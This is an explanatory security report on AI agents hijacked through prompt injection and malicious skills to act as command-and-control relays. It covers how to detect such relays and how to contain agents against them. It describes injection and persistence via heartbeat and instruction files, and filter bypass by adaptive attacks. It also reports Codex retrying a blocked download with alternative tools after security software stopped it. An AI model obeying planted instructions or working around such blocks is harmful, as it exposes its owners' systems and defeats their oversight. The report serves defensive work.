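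Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. When Zhang and colleagues studied it in early 2026, it scanned skills automatically for malware but did not require human review. A clean scan offers limited reassurance, because the researchers' adapted skills passed every check on Hermes Agent, a similar assistant with a stricter scanner, and the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials there.

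### Attacks outside the laboratory

Malicious skills are also the clearest case of attackers using one of these routes in practice. MITRE recorded skills for OpenClaw that installed a password stealer. Trend Micro found members of a criminal forum discussing skills as a way to run botnets, though the posts don't show that anyone has done it.

Four other real cases come close to agent hijacking: SesameOp, QUIETVAULT, the group of agents Mandiant found in a victim's cloud systems, and MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's changes to Claude Code's settings.

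As far as the published accounts show, none of the five kinds of attack observed up to December 2026 involved an operator using injected instructions to send a victim's own agent one command after another. The demonstrations by HiddenLayer, Zenity Labs and Rehberger did this, or came close, on agents the researchers controlled.

Five is a minimum, because companies often keep intrusions private and an investigator who found a password stealer might never ask whether an agent had installed it. Still, an assessor can reasonably check the list of installed skills first, since attacks through skills have high success rates in tests and real attackers have used them. The next things to check are the settings and instruction files that the agent loads when it starts.

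## Detecting a relay

Checking an agent's skills and settings doesn't reveal changes an attacker makes later, so defenders also need ways to detect a relay that is already running. A relay can leave traces on the network, on the machine and in the agent's own records, and these traces differ between the four forms.

| Form | On the network | On the machine | In the agent's records | Hidden from the victim |
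|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message-store relay | A program contacting an AI service's API, often over many days | A malicious program or library, sometimes a shell | Nothing, because no agent takes part | What the malware and operator leave in the account |
| Fetch relay | Visits to an AI assistant's web page | An unfamiliar program with a hidden browser component | Nothing on the victim's side | The page the assistant opened |
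| Hijacked agent | Normal traffic to the model, plus visits to the operator's server or a chat service | Changed instruction files, new scheduled tasks, shells under the agent | The planted text, its source and the tool calls that followed | Anything the logs omit |
| Attacker-run agent | Traffic to a model from a machine that never had any, sometimes many outgoing scans | A new agent, or an existing one that an unusual program started | The intruder's requests and tool calls, if the logs survive | How the intruder first got in |

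A company that monitors only its agents would miss message-store and fetch relays completely.

### Connections to AI services

Microsoft published a query with its SesameOp analysis that finds programs connecting to OpenAI's API. It searches the connection records that Microsoft's security software keeps for each computer, which name the program behind each connection. For each program, the query lists the total number of connections to the API, the number of days on which the program connected and the number of devices it connected from.

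An analyst might find an approved coding tool on 300 laptops and an obscure utility on one server that connected on 29 of the last 30 days. Only the utility needs explaining. Names can mislead, though. SesameOp ran inside genuine Visual Studio utilities, so it would probably have appeared in the list under the name of a Microsoft tool. A programming tool may contact OpenAI for ordinary reasons, but it is strange to find one doing so on a server where nobody writes programs.

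The query covers only OpenAI, so a company needs a version for each AI service it wants to watch. Daily totals also don't show whether a program connects every few minutes, so the analyst has to check the time of each connection.

Regularly timed connections are weak evidence of a relay on their own. Many harmless programs check for updates or messages on a timer, and an uncompromised OpenClaw agent contacts its model every half hour because of its heartbeat. If an attacker has changed the heartbeat file, connections to the attacker's server will follow the same schedule as ordinary traffic, so an unfamiliar address is a better clue. Irregular timing doesn't rule out a relay, though. Embrace The Red predicts that hijacked agents will need few check-ins and will pass on information only occasionally.

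For fetch relays, Check Point Research advises companies to treat AI services as sensitive destinations and to watch for automated use. Such use is hard to spot on a service that people use without logging in, because administrators have no company account history to review. A company that decrypts web traffic at its own gateway may be able to read the prompt, which contains the operator's address, but other companies need evidence from the infected machine.

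Encryption hides the contents of a connection, and sometimes the destination is also unclear, because many AI services sit behind content-delivery networks and share addresses with unrelated websites. Agent Detector, a free Windows tool for finding AI agents that a company has not approved, identifies connections to these services from the computer's temporary store of recent name lookups. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a test by the tool's developers, in which agents kept one connection open to each of four AI services while the tool scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. The tool identified the connection in 168 of 288 scans, but in none after about five minutes, because the stored name had expired. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent like this, so it is better to log each lookup as it happens.

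The size and timing of encrypted packets can also reveal which agent produced the traffic. Canale and Soulis cite a system called AgentPrint that identified agents this way with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines the share of cases a detector catches with the share of its findings that are right, and a perfect score is 1. But a defender who knows that traffic comes from OpenClaw still doesn't know whether an outsider is directing the agent.

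### Shells, hidden browsers and ordinary coding agents

Security software can record which program started which. An analyst has good reason to investigate when an unknown file in a temporary folder starts a shell, but a coding agent that starts one is probably doing so as part of its normal work.

Canale and Soulis found that agents are hard to identify from their shells and connections alone. They wrote 12 small agents and ran 9 harmless workloads for comparison. Three of the workloads were "behavioural twins", which copied an agent's script, shell and connections but contacted an ordinary service, such as a software library, instead of an AI model. Two simple rules that looked for an encrypted connection and a shell flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. Agent Detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known AI service, flagged none of the harmless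 workloads. With an ordinary user's rights, it found each agent in at least three of five runs. The researchers had corrected the tool using some of these cases and ran everything on one computer, so it would probably perform worse in a real company.

A tool like this can detect an attacker-run agent on a machine that should have no agent. It can't distinguish a hijacked agent from the same agent working for its owner, because both run the same program and contact the same model provider.

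Periodic scans also miss a lot of agent activity. One test agent, which called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection between calls, showed up in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans. The tool found no trace of an agent that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan. It also missed one inside Windows' built-in Linux system, which runs as a separate virtual machine. Canale and Soulis suggest that continuous recording could catch short-lived agents, with a rule that reports any program looking up an AI service and then starting a shell. They have not tested the rule. It might not have caught SesameOp, which ran its commands through a script engine inside its own process and so may never have started a shell.

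Microsoft's security software has an alert for the way SesameOp's library loaded into the Visual Studio utilities, but Microsoft warns that unrelated activity can also trigger it.

A fetch relay's hidden browser component, such as WebView2, is suspicious when an unfamiliar program uses it to visit an AI assistant. Its presence alone is weak evidence, because Microsoft installs WebView2 on every Windows 11 computer for ordinary programs to use. A detection rule should also cover similar components, since an attacker doesn't have to use WebView2.

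Legitimate agents already set off rules written for intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* gives a week of data from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Counted by machine, 56.2% of the blocked actions by AI agents involved access to credentials, and 28.8% involved running programs. Among rules that only record an action, 34.0% of the matches fell under command and control. Sophos doesn't say how many machines these percentages represent, and calls the data a first pass.

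In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official site, using a Windows tool that attackers also use for downloads. When Sophos' software blocked it, Codex tried several variations and then a different tool. Analysts used to treat such persistence as a sign of a live attacker, because a simple script would have given up. Sophos argues that some rules need adjusting for known agents, but that others should keep firing, such as those that detect the decryption of passwords saved in a browser, which is risky whoever asked for it.

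### Changes to instruction files

Integrity monitoring records a fingerprint, a short value computed from a file's contents, and raises an alert when it changes. Embrace The Red recommends it for agents' configuration files and skills. Monitoring could have revealed HiddenLayer's edit to OpenClaw's heartbeat file and MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's changes to Claude Code's settings if it had covered those files.

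The method suits files that rarely change, such as settings, startup commands, skills and the file that describes the agent's identity. An agent may rewrite its memory file every day, and an owner who gets an alert each time will soon ignore the alerts. For files that change this often, the monitor can keep every version and raise an alert only when an addition contains a new outside address or an instruction to repeat something on a schedule.

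An alert is much more useful if it includes the added text and names the program that wrote it. The owner's text editor and the agent can make identical edits, but one the agent made while summarising a web page deserves a closer look. Somebody also has to read the file before the monitor first fingerprints it, or the monitor may treat planted text as normal. The company should keep the fingerprints where the agent can't change them.

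Zenity Labs' demonstration shows why scheduled tasks need monitoring too. Its task rewrote the agent's identity file every two minutes. Rewriting identical text leaves the file's fingerprint unchanged, so a monitor that compared only contents would have reported the first edit and nothing afterwards. A defender who also recorded new tasks and the time of each write would have seen both the new task and the repeated writes.

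The list of files needs maintenance. Agent Detector reads agent settings in the user's profile folder but misses those stored inside a project. An early version also reported leftover files from a Copilot command-line tool that nobody had installed, because another Copilot product had started using the same folder.

### A minimum log record

Only the agent's records can connect an action to the text that caused it. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a detection system at Uber that covers more than 7,200 computers and 10,000 agent sessions a day. Every hour, a small program reads the histories that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code store on each machine. It reconstructs the user's prompts, the model's reasoning, the tool calls with their arguments and results, and the agent's configuration. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a support ticket, and the agent reads the machine's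 access keys and sends a web request. Conventional security software would record the file access and the request, but not that the user had asked only for a summary.

For finding relays, a record of each step should contain at least the following:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Time, machine, user account and session | Matching the step to network and machine logs |
| Agent, version and model | Knowing which model read the content |
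| What started the step | Separating a user's message from a chat message, heartbeat or scheduled task |
| Source of each new piece of context, with a copy or fingerprint | Tracing an instruction to a web page, email, file or person |
| Tool call with full arguments and result | Seeing exactly what the agent did |
| Who or what approved the call | Finding actions that no person reviewed |
| Programs started and outside addresses contacted | Checking the agent's account against other logs |
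| Instruction files and scheduled tasks changed, with the old and new text | Finding instructions that will outlast the session |

Uber's system has no separate field for the source of each piece of context, though an analyst can often work out the source from the tool call that fetched the context.

An agent that can run commands may be able to edit its own history before an hourly collection copies it. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a way to collect evidence without relying on that history. The method captures prompts before they are encrypted and replies after they are decrypted, inside the agent's software, and records system activity separately. It links a reply to an action if the agent or one of its child programs acted soon afterwards, or if the same file name, address or command appears in both. These links can be wrong when an agent does several things at once, but a hijacked agent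 can't remove them just by deleting its chat history.

An owner who reads only the chat may see nothing wrong. OpenClaw lets an agent finish a heartbeat without sending a message, and Embrace The Red found that planted instructions could exploit this. Agents sometimes remark in their notes that an instruction is suspicious, but *Prompt Control* (Cardiet, 2026) points out that most agents are not set up to treat such a remark as a security event. A company could search the logs for these remarks with little effort.

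Detailed logs create a privacy risk because prompts can contain passwords, private messages and company code. Uber removes secrets from its logs where it can, lets only security staff read them and keeps them for 13 months. Keeping logs that long is useful because an investigator may need to find a web page that an agent read months before anyone noticed a problem.

An AI agent's session logs can reveal what an attacker used it to do. Trend Micro obtained 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking attacker who used Google's Gemini CLI. The logs covered about a month in the spring of 2026 and showed the attacker using the agent to move a command-and-control server and run a small botnet. An agent that an attacker runs on a victim's machine could leave similar logs there, unless the attacker deletes them.

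### Following a suspicious sequence

The log below is invented. It follows one OpenClaw agent through a morning, using some of the fields above.

| Time | What started the step | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | The user asked for a summary of a web page | Fetched the page from a site it had never visited |
| 09:15 | The same request | Added a line to its heartbeat file, containing an address that also appeared on the page |
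| 09:30, 10:00 and 10:30 | Heartbeat | Fetched a short text from that address |
| 11:00 | Heartbeat | Fetched a longer text, then ran two shell commands that listed and uploaded files |

Any row could be harmless on its own, because agents routinely read new sites, save reminders, poll addresses and run shell commands. Alerting on every event would produce more alerts than an analyst could review.

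The order of events reveals the attack. An address appeared first in an outsider's text and then in a file of instructions the agent follows, and text from that address came just before the shell commands. The user asked only for a summary, which doesn't explain any of the later steps. Finding the same address in three places is stronger evidence than timing alone, since an agent may do several unrelated things in one morning.

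The sequence still doesn't prove that the agent is being used as a relay. If the user had asked the agent to install a tool from an online guide, and the guide set up an update check every half hour, the log could look almost the same. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst has to read the user's request and the added line.

The steps may also be days apart, with the agent reading the page in one session and running the first shell command in another. A detector that scores each session separately would miss part of the attack, so the logs need to be searchable by address and file name across sessions. Cardiet also argues that one alert is not enough to explain a hijacked agent and that the signal emerges over time. Her employer, Vectra AI, sells a product that links such events, but her argument does not depend on using it.

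When a relay doesn't use an agent on the victim's machine, the analyst needs to look for a different sequence of events. For a message-store or fetch relay, the analyst can look for an unfamiliar program that contacts an AI service and then runs commands. For an attacker-run agent, a remote login followed by an agent starting and a broad search for credentials would be a reason to investigate.

### Why most alerts will be false

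Attacks are rare compared with ordinary sessions, and this limits what even a good detector can do. Let *p* be the share of sessions that are malicious, *s* the detector's sensitivity (the share of malicious sessions it catches) and *f* its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless sessions it flags). The share of alerts that are true is:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a company has 10,000 sessions a day and one is malicious. Its detector catches 95% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it raises 0.95 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are true. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the team spends nearly 17 hours a day on them.

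If the company adds a second, independent signal of the same quality and investigates only when both fire, the sensitivity falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The company then gets about 0.9 true alerts and one false alert a day, so about 47% of its alerts are true. It misses almost twice as many attacks as before, but the team can look at every alert.

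One malicious session a day is also a high rate. If there were one every hundred days, only about 0.9% of alerts would be true, even using the two signals together.

Two signals are independent if a harmless session that sets off the first is no more likely than other harmless sessions to set off the second. Real signals are rarely independent. For example, when an owner installs a new skill, the agent's instruction files change, a scheduled task may appear, and the agent may contact a new address, so one harmless action can set off three signals. If the second signal fires on half of the first one's false alarms, the company still gets about 50 false alerts a day, and only about 1.8% of its alerts are true.

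Combining evidence from different sources reduces false alarms somewhat. A new address in the network log and a file change the user never requested share fewer innocent causes than two network-timing alerts do. The company has to measure how often both signals appear in the same harmless session, using its own data, because multiplying their separate false-alarm rates underestimates the combined rate.

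### How detectors have performed in tests

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven published evaluations of detectors that read agents' activity. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, a far higher share than a company would normally see.

They then tested several detectors and calculated how each would perform if attacks were rarer. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would score a randomly chosen hijacked session above a randomly chosen harmless one about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At its working threshold, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct. If 0.1% were hijacked, only 0.4% would be.

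The share of alerts that were true depended almost as much on the kind of harmless session as on the number of attacks. The detector flagged 12% of plainly harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions written to resemble attacks. At the 2% attack rate, between 3.9% and 11.7% of its alerts would be true, depending on the mix of harmless sessions. A company whose staff give agents unusual jobs should expect a share near 3.9%.

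Most of the detectors were trained on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. On recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo, they did no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Unfamiliar tools were a problem even within AgentDrift. When the researchers hid the names of about half the tools, the detector above no longer outperformed a simpler one that had never used tool names. The more complex detector also relied partly on a feature of the planted text that an attacker controls. When the researchers changed that feature, the share of attacks it caught fell from 77% to 3%.

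AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, transferred better. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions and has it judge whether each action serves the request. It reached an AUROC of about 0.93 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark, but false alarms remained a problem. At the 2% attack rate, about 10% of its alerts on AgentDojo would be true with an open Llama model as the judge. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, 32% of alerts would be true on AgentDojo but only 5% on AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that a company should check a detector's threshold on its own traffic before trusting the alerts.

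Uber's system has the best evidence from real use. It runs a lightweight screen on every session, then has a stronger model investigate the suspicious ones, with access to tools' source code and company policy. On Li and colleagues' benchmark of 302 tasks, the system caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. With a sample that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, which would mean more than 100 false alerts a day at Uber's volume. When the system skipped the first screen and investigated every task, it caught about 80% of attacks but raised two false alarms.

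In daily operation, Uber's analysts judged 49% of the alerts false and 34% true. The other 17% correctly flagged activity that wasn't malicious, mostly by the company's own security testers. The true alerts mainly concerned passwords and keys that staff had accidentally exposed, which happens far more often than hijacking, so the 34% is weak evidence of how well the system finds relays. Nobody can calculate its real sensitivity either, because Uber doesn't know which attacks the system missed.

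The same system caught all 38 attacks in a test on AgentDojo, with three false alarms on 55 harmless tasks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a simple text search would have done nearly as well. Abbasi and colleagues found that five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful AgentDojo attacks they studied and in none of the harmless sessions. Real attackers don't have to use those phrases.

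Some detectors have high reported scores but need information that few companies have. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) gives two examples. TraceAegis has a reported F1 score above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each kind of task. MindGuard has a reported average precision of 94% to 99% in detecting tools with malicious descriptions, but it needs the model's internal attention values, which a company using a hosted model normally can't see.

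### What only the AI provider can see

The provider of a hosted service has evidence that no victim can collect. In a message-store relay, the provider can see every machine that uses the account and everything those machines store there. It could reasonably look for accounts that, like SesameOp's, store and delete encrypted messages without ever running a model. Some legitimate software may do the same, though, and malware that uses a stolen key would be harder to pick out.

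With a fetch relay, the provider can see the prompt, the page the assistant opened and the answer. It can also compare sessions from different victims. One company might see a single odd visit to Copilot, while Microsoft could see visitors from twenty companies asking for the same little-known cat site at regular intervals. Microsoft would still have to infer the abuse from that pattern, and to warn the affected companies, it would have to work out which company each anonymous visitor belonged to.

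The provider that hosts a hijacked agent's model receives the planted text along with the user's request and generates the tool call that follows, so it could look for the same text across many customers. It may not know whether the agent's owner approved the instruction, and it can't see commands that a scheduled task runs without involving the model. If the model runs on the victim's own hardware, no provider has records, and an investigator will have only the victim's logs.

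## Containing an agent before it is hijacked

Because most alerts are false, a company may find a relay late or never. It can limit the harm in advance by removing something the relay needs, such as a route to the operator. Every such control also stops some ordinary work.

| Control | What it cuts | Closest ATLAS mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Egress control | The route to the operator, for commands and results | Segmentation of AI Agent Components (AML.M0032) |
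| Container or dedicated machine | What a command can reach | AML.M0032 |
| Limited accounts and tools | What the agent can do in connected systems | Permissions for privileged agents, single-user agents and tools (AML.M0026, M0027 and M0028) |
| Write-protected instruction files | Check-ins in later sessions | Memory Hardening (AML.M0031) |
| Human approval | Actions a person would refuse | Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions (AML.M0029) |
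| Fewer tool calls after reading outside content | The step from planted text to action | Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data (AML.M0030) |
| Separate components for reading and acting | The same step, with less loss of ordinary work | AML.M0030 and M0032 |

An analyst who starts from AML.T0108, the entry for hijacked agents, won't find most of these mitigations. In release 2026.07, MITRE links that entry to Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020), but not to logging (AML.M0024) or any mitigation from AML.M0026 to AML.M0031. MITRE's definition of guardrails includes permission checks and human approval, but many readers will take the word to mean filters for malicious text. Such filters have done badly against attackers who adapt to them.

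The missing links are probably an oversight, because MITRE links all five mitigations (AML.M0026 to AML.M0030) to AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), which a hijacked agent depends on. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue matching attacks to defences, has a page for AML.T0108 but doesn't yet list the files, programs or traffic the technique involves.

### Egress control

Egress controls limit which outside addresses a machine or program may contact. The strictest kind, an allowlist, permits only listed addresses. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, calls this the strongest control against prompt injection. He reasons that an attacker who has hijacked an agent still has to get the data out, and can't if the agent can reach only destinations the company chose. The same rule blocks the operator's commands, because the agent has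 to fetch them.

The allowlist has to cover the shell as well as the web tool, and the agent must not be able to change it. Anthropic runs remote sessions of Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, in a sandbox that sends all its traffic through a proxy, a server that forwards only permitted requests. The sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass the proxy. A company that builds its own proxy may miss requests from a web tool that runs on the AI provider's servers. The company's network carries only the connection to the provider, so the company has to restrict that tool in the provider's settings.

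An allowlist stops the agent from following links to unlisted sites, something developers need it to do every day. If adding an address takes a week, they will ask for very broad entries or use an agent the company doesn't know about.

Clinton's argument also assumes that the attacker controls nothing on the listed sites. That assumption fails for GitHub, where an assistant copied internal code to a repository that Mandiant's testers controlled. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives email as another example, since a planted prompt can make an agent with permission to send email put sensitive data in a plausible message.

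A company can reduce this risk by allowlisting its own repositories instead of all of GitHub, and by keeping an internal copy of the public software packages its developers use. The proxy must then decrypt traffic to check full URLs rather than just domain names.

The list also has to include the AI provider's address, which could let through malware like SesameOp, which passed its commands through an account at an AI provider. To prevent this, the proxy can add the company's own key to these requests and reject any that arrive with a different key.

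### Isolation and limited accounts

An agent hijacked inside a container or on a dedicated machine can still check in and run commands, but those commands can affect less. Embrace The Red describes how Rehberger runs OpenClaw on a separate machine, without administrator rights and with separate accounts and inboxes, so that the agent can't delete his email. MITRE recommends rebuilding a container from a clean image before each run.

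Isolation is much less useful if the container holds valuable passwords or keys. Clinton's rule is that the environment where the agent runs should never hold a credential worth stealing. In Cowork's remote sessions, the agent sends a request without a key, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the key. A hijacked agent could still misuse the connected account during the session, but the attacker couldn't steal the key and use it later. Clinton reports that by July 2026 an internal agent was writing more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff and agents submitted for review. The agent works in temporary virtual machines that have no access to production keys, and a person reviews the code before it is merged.

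The agent's accounts need similar limits. Clinton prefers either a single-purpose account for the agent or a person's own account with that person at the keyboard. He thinks accountability becomes unclear when an agent uses someone's identity in systems that nobody is watching. MITRE says an agent acting for a user should have no permissions the user lacks. That rule alone could still give a system administrator's agent very broad permissions, so the company should also limit the agent to those its task needs.

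Embrace The Red found that sandboxing OpenClaw was complex and that some basic uses stopped working. McCauley and colleagues found that a display bug made OpenClaw's settings page show the web tool as disabled when it was enabled. Because settings pages can be wrong, operators should test the limits from inside the container.

A sandboxed agent may also be able to message an agent with more power. In an example from Embrace The Red, a subagent reads an email and passes a summary to the main agent, which may then follow an instruction that survived in the summary.

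Something similar happened at Anthropic without an attacker. The company's incident-response agent could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents, but couldn't change code. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause of a fault before any human arrived, and used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production.

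Clinton concludes that controls should limit an agent's access and actions instead of relying on what today's model can't do. The case also shows that a list of an agent's permissions should include those of every agent it can message. An agent should treat messages from another agent as outside content if the sender reads outside content.

### Instruction files

Write protection stops a single successful injection from controlling later sessions. McCauley and colleagues recommend putting a barrier around the agent's workspace that the agent can't bypass, and requiring the user to approve any change to its standing instructions, tools or skills. On an ordinary computer, a different system account can own these files and give the agent read-only access. Unlike a limit on shell commands, this works whichever tool the agent uses to edit files. The protection must also cover startup commands,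 scheduled tasks and chat connections, because an attacker could use any of them to bring the agent back.

Some memory has to stay writable, or the agent can't remember that its owner prefers short replies. MITRE advises recording where each memory came from, keeping earlier versions, and isolating or reversing suspicious changes. It also says saved data should not become instructions with more authority. For example, the agent can automatically save a note that a customer's office is in Leeds, but "check this address every morning" should wait for approval.

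The owner may approve something harmful. MITRE warns that the model can receive a fuller description of a tool than the user interface shows, so a person reviewing the tool may not see the planted part. A malicious tool can also do harm without influencing the model. MITRE's example is an email tool that sends the requested message and silently copies it to the attacker. If the owner has approved a malicious tool, write protection would preserve it.

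### Human approval

Requiring approval can stop a harmful command or upload even after an injection has succeeded, but people stop reading requests when there are too many. If an agent asks 150 times a day and each request takes ten seconds to read, its owner spends 25 minutes a day on approvals, about as much time as the OpenClaw user who gave up on them. If the agent asks only before sending, publishing or deleting something, and does so five times a day, the owner needs less than a minute and has more reason to read each request.

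MITRE likewise recommends stricter approval for actions with more serious consequences, and approval by several people for the most serious ones. Each approval request should show the exact command, recipient or address, because a hijacked agent may describe its action misleadingly.

Removing an agent's ability to take an action is safer than having it ask permission first. Clinton suggests letting an agent that reads web pages draft emails but not send them. If a company fears that an agent will delete a database, it can remove the delete function from the agent's tools. Clinton acknowledges that a general shell or browser undermines this, because the agent could delete the database through either. McCauley and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the general shell with narrow tools that each do one job, such as running a project's tests. An agent with narrow tools can't improvise when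 a job needs something nobody anticipated, and developers often use coding agents for such jobs.

Approval also requires someone to be available. An unattended agent can save its requests until morning, but an owner who wants the work finished overnight may approve whole categories of requests in advance.

### Separating reading from acting

Under MITRE's AML.M0030, once untrusted text enters the context, the software blocks automatic tool calls or asks the user to confirm them. This prevents injected instructions from triggering tool calls automatically. It would also stop a coding agent from running tests after reading a web page, unless somebody approved each run.

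Architectural defences try to preserve more of this work by tracking which text influenced which decision. CaMeL, a well-known example, has the model write its plan in a restricted form of Python and checks each tool call based on where its data came from. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes several other designs that keep outside text away from the planning model, including DRIFT, ACE and PFI.

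Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a design from Microsoft that shows clearly how this works. Its software does the following during a task:

1. It labels the data. Each piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and also carries a list of people who may read it. The user's request is trusted, and a web page or a stranger's email is untrusted.
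2. It combines labels when data mixes. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, which the researchers write as T ⊔ U = U. If Ana, Ben and Cy may read one document and Ben, Cy and Dee another, only Ben and Cy may read a text made from both.
3. It hides untrusted results. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, the software stores the data in a variable, a named container, and gives the planning model only the name.
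4. It lets the model use the name. The model can request a tool call that includes the variable, and the software inserts the contents when it runs the call.
5. It sends questions about the contents to a second model. This "quarantined" model reads the hidden text but has no tools. The software can force its answer into a fixed form, such as yes or no.
6. It checks every tool call. Under the strict policy, a consequential action goes ahead only if the choice of tool and all the details supplied to it are trusted. A separate rule stops data from going to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

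Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. In an ordinary agent, the model reads the emails before it writes the Slack request, so a malicious email can change the recipient or cause a different action. In FIDES, the planning model requests the emails without reading them, has the quarantined model summarise them, and refers to the summary by a variable name in the Slack request. A policy can require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message, so the task succeeds. A malicious email can still make the summary false, but it can't change who receives it.

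Restricting an answer to a fixed set of options limits the attacker's influence. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice from eight options carries three, which is too little for a new command. An attacker who controls one bit can still do harm if the question is whether a package is safe to install.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks and injection attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. When they turned off the policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding the text was not enough by itself.

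The perfect score warrants some caution because a simple text search would also catch most successful AgentDojo attacks. A better reason for confidence is that the policy check uses labels instead of the attack's text, so rewording the planted text doesn't help the attacker.

With the checks on and GPT-4o as the model, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gain was 16%, close to the result when a human made the choices. Without the checks, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent. That loss comes from the variables and the second model, and any tasks the policy blocks would add to it. GPT-4o and o1 are both old, and the larger gain with o1 suggests that better models handle the variables more easily.

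A strict policy mostly hinders tasks in which the next step depends on outside text. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed series of tool calls completes it whatever the data is. Forwarding three emails is data-independent, but "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not, because the agent has to read the list before it knows what to do. If strangers can add to that list, the policy will block much of the work. A coding agent that follows a project's setup guide has the same problem.

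FIDES assumes that the user's messages, the agent's configuration, its standing instructions and its tool descriptions are trustworthy. An attacker who edited OpenClaw's heartbeat file would break that assumption if the software loaded the file as trusted text in the next session. FIDES labels what tools write as well as what they return, so it could mark the edited file as untrusted, but only if the label lasted as long as the file. FIDES also allows small leaks, since someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may learn something about the hidden data.

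### Filters and model training

A filter checks text for signs of injection before the model reads it, or checks a tool call before the software runs it. Developers can also train the model to ignore planted instructions. Both methods can reduce successful attacks with little effect on ordinary work, but neither guarantees that an attack will fail.

When McCauley and colleagues tested OpenClaw, it marked content from only certain outside sources as untrusted, and they got past the marking easily. They recommend using a trained classifier instead of fixed text patterns, and routing all of the agent's model traffic through a single point. They also warn that the injection can manipulate a second model used as a judge.

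Filters and training have generally done badly in adaptive testing, where the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper, *Adaptive attacks break defenses against indirect prompt injection attacks on LLM agents*. *PACE* (2026) cites *The attacker moves second*; according to that paper's subtitle, stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Similarly, Claude Code's Auto Mode passed a commissioned test, but Rehberger later got past it.

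Training can still help. *SecPO* (2026) reports that adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks while it learns, substantially reduced the success of strong attacks not included in the training. The trained version of Qwen3.6-27B completed 43 of 60 ordinary tasks, the same number as the original, but 60 tasks are too few to rule out a small loss in performance. Attacks that are new to the model are also an easier test than an attacker who studies the model.

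One of those tasks required the agent to act on untrusted data, an ability that training can preserve but strict separation may remove. A user asked the agent to check the rating of shoes bought that day and, if it was below 4.0, to buy another pair for no more than $100. The agent found a rating of 3.2 and bought a pair rated 4.4 for $80.49. The decision to buy depended on the shop's data, so FIDES would need a policy that let an untrusted rating trigger a purchase.

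### Redesigning a coding agent

In an earlier example, a programmer's agent read a library's release notes and fixed her failing test. The agent ran on her laptop with her permissions, and its web tool and shell could reach any address. If the release notes contained planted instructions and the model obeyed them, the agent would fetch a command from the attacker's server, run it and upload the result. It would also add a line to an instruction file so that later sessions checked for more commands.

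The table adds the controls one at a time and keeps the earlier ones in place.

| Control added | C2 stage it removes | What the attacker can still do | Ordinary work it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container with a copy of the project and none of her logins | None, but commands reach only the container | Send commands and collect the project's code | Tests that need a database or device on her laptop |
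| Allowlist for all the container's traffic | Check-in, command and result through the operator's own server | Use a listed site that hosts outsiders' content | Reading unlisted documentation; installers that download from other sites |
| Company repositories and an internal package copy in place of whole public sites | The same stages through those sites | Damage the project; plant text for the next session | Work on public projects; using a new release on the day it appears |
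| Read-only instruction files and no scheduled tasks | The next check-in | Hijack one session at a time | The agent saving its own notes about the project |
| A separate reader for web pages, with no shell | Most of the initial injection | Make the reader give a wrong answer; plant instructions in a package | Following a long setup guide |
| Human approval before code leaves the container | Release of harmful code that a reviewer notices | Hide a change that the reviewer misses | Finishing and publishing work overnight |

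The container comes first because it protects her email and saved passwords straight away, even though it leaves the whole C2 cycle working.

The allowlist is the strongest of these defenses against a relay. But if the library's website isn't listed, the agent can't read the release notes, and her original task fails. The separate reader can read them instead. It can be allowed to visit more sites because it has no shell and no secrets, and the software can restrict the form of its answer. For the failing test, the coding agent needs only the function's new name, so the software can require the reader to choose from the functions in the installed library. The coding agent must not be able to write the web address the reader opens, or a hijacked agent could put project code in the address.

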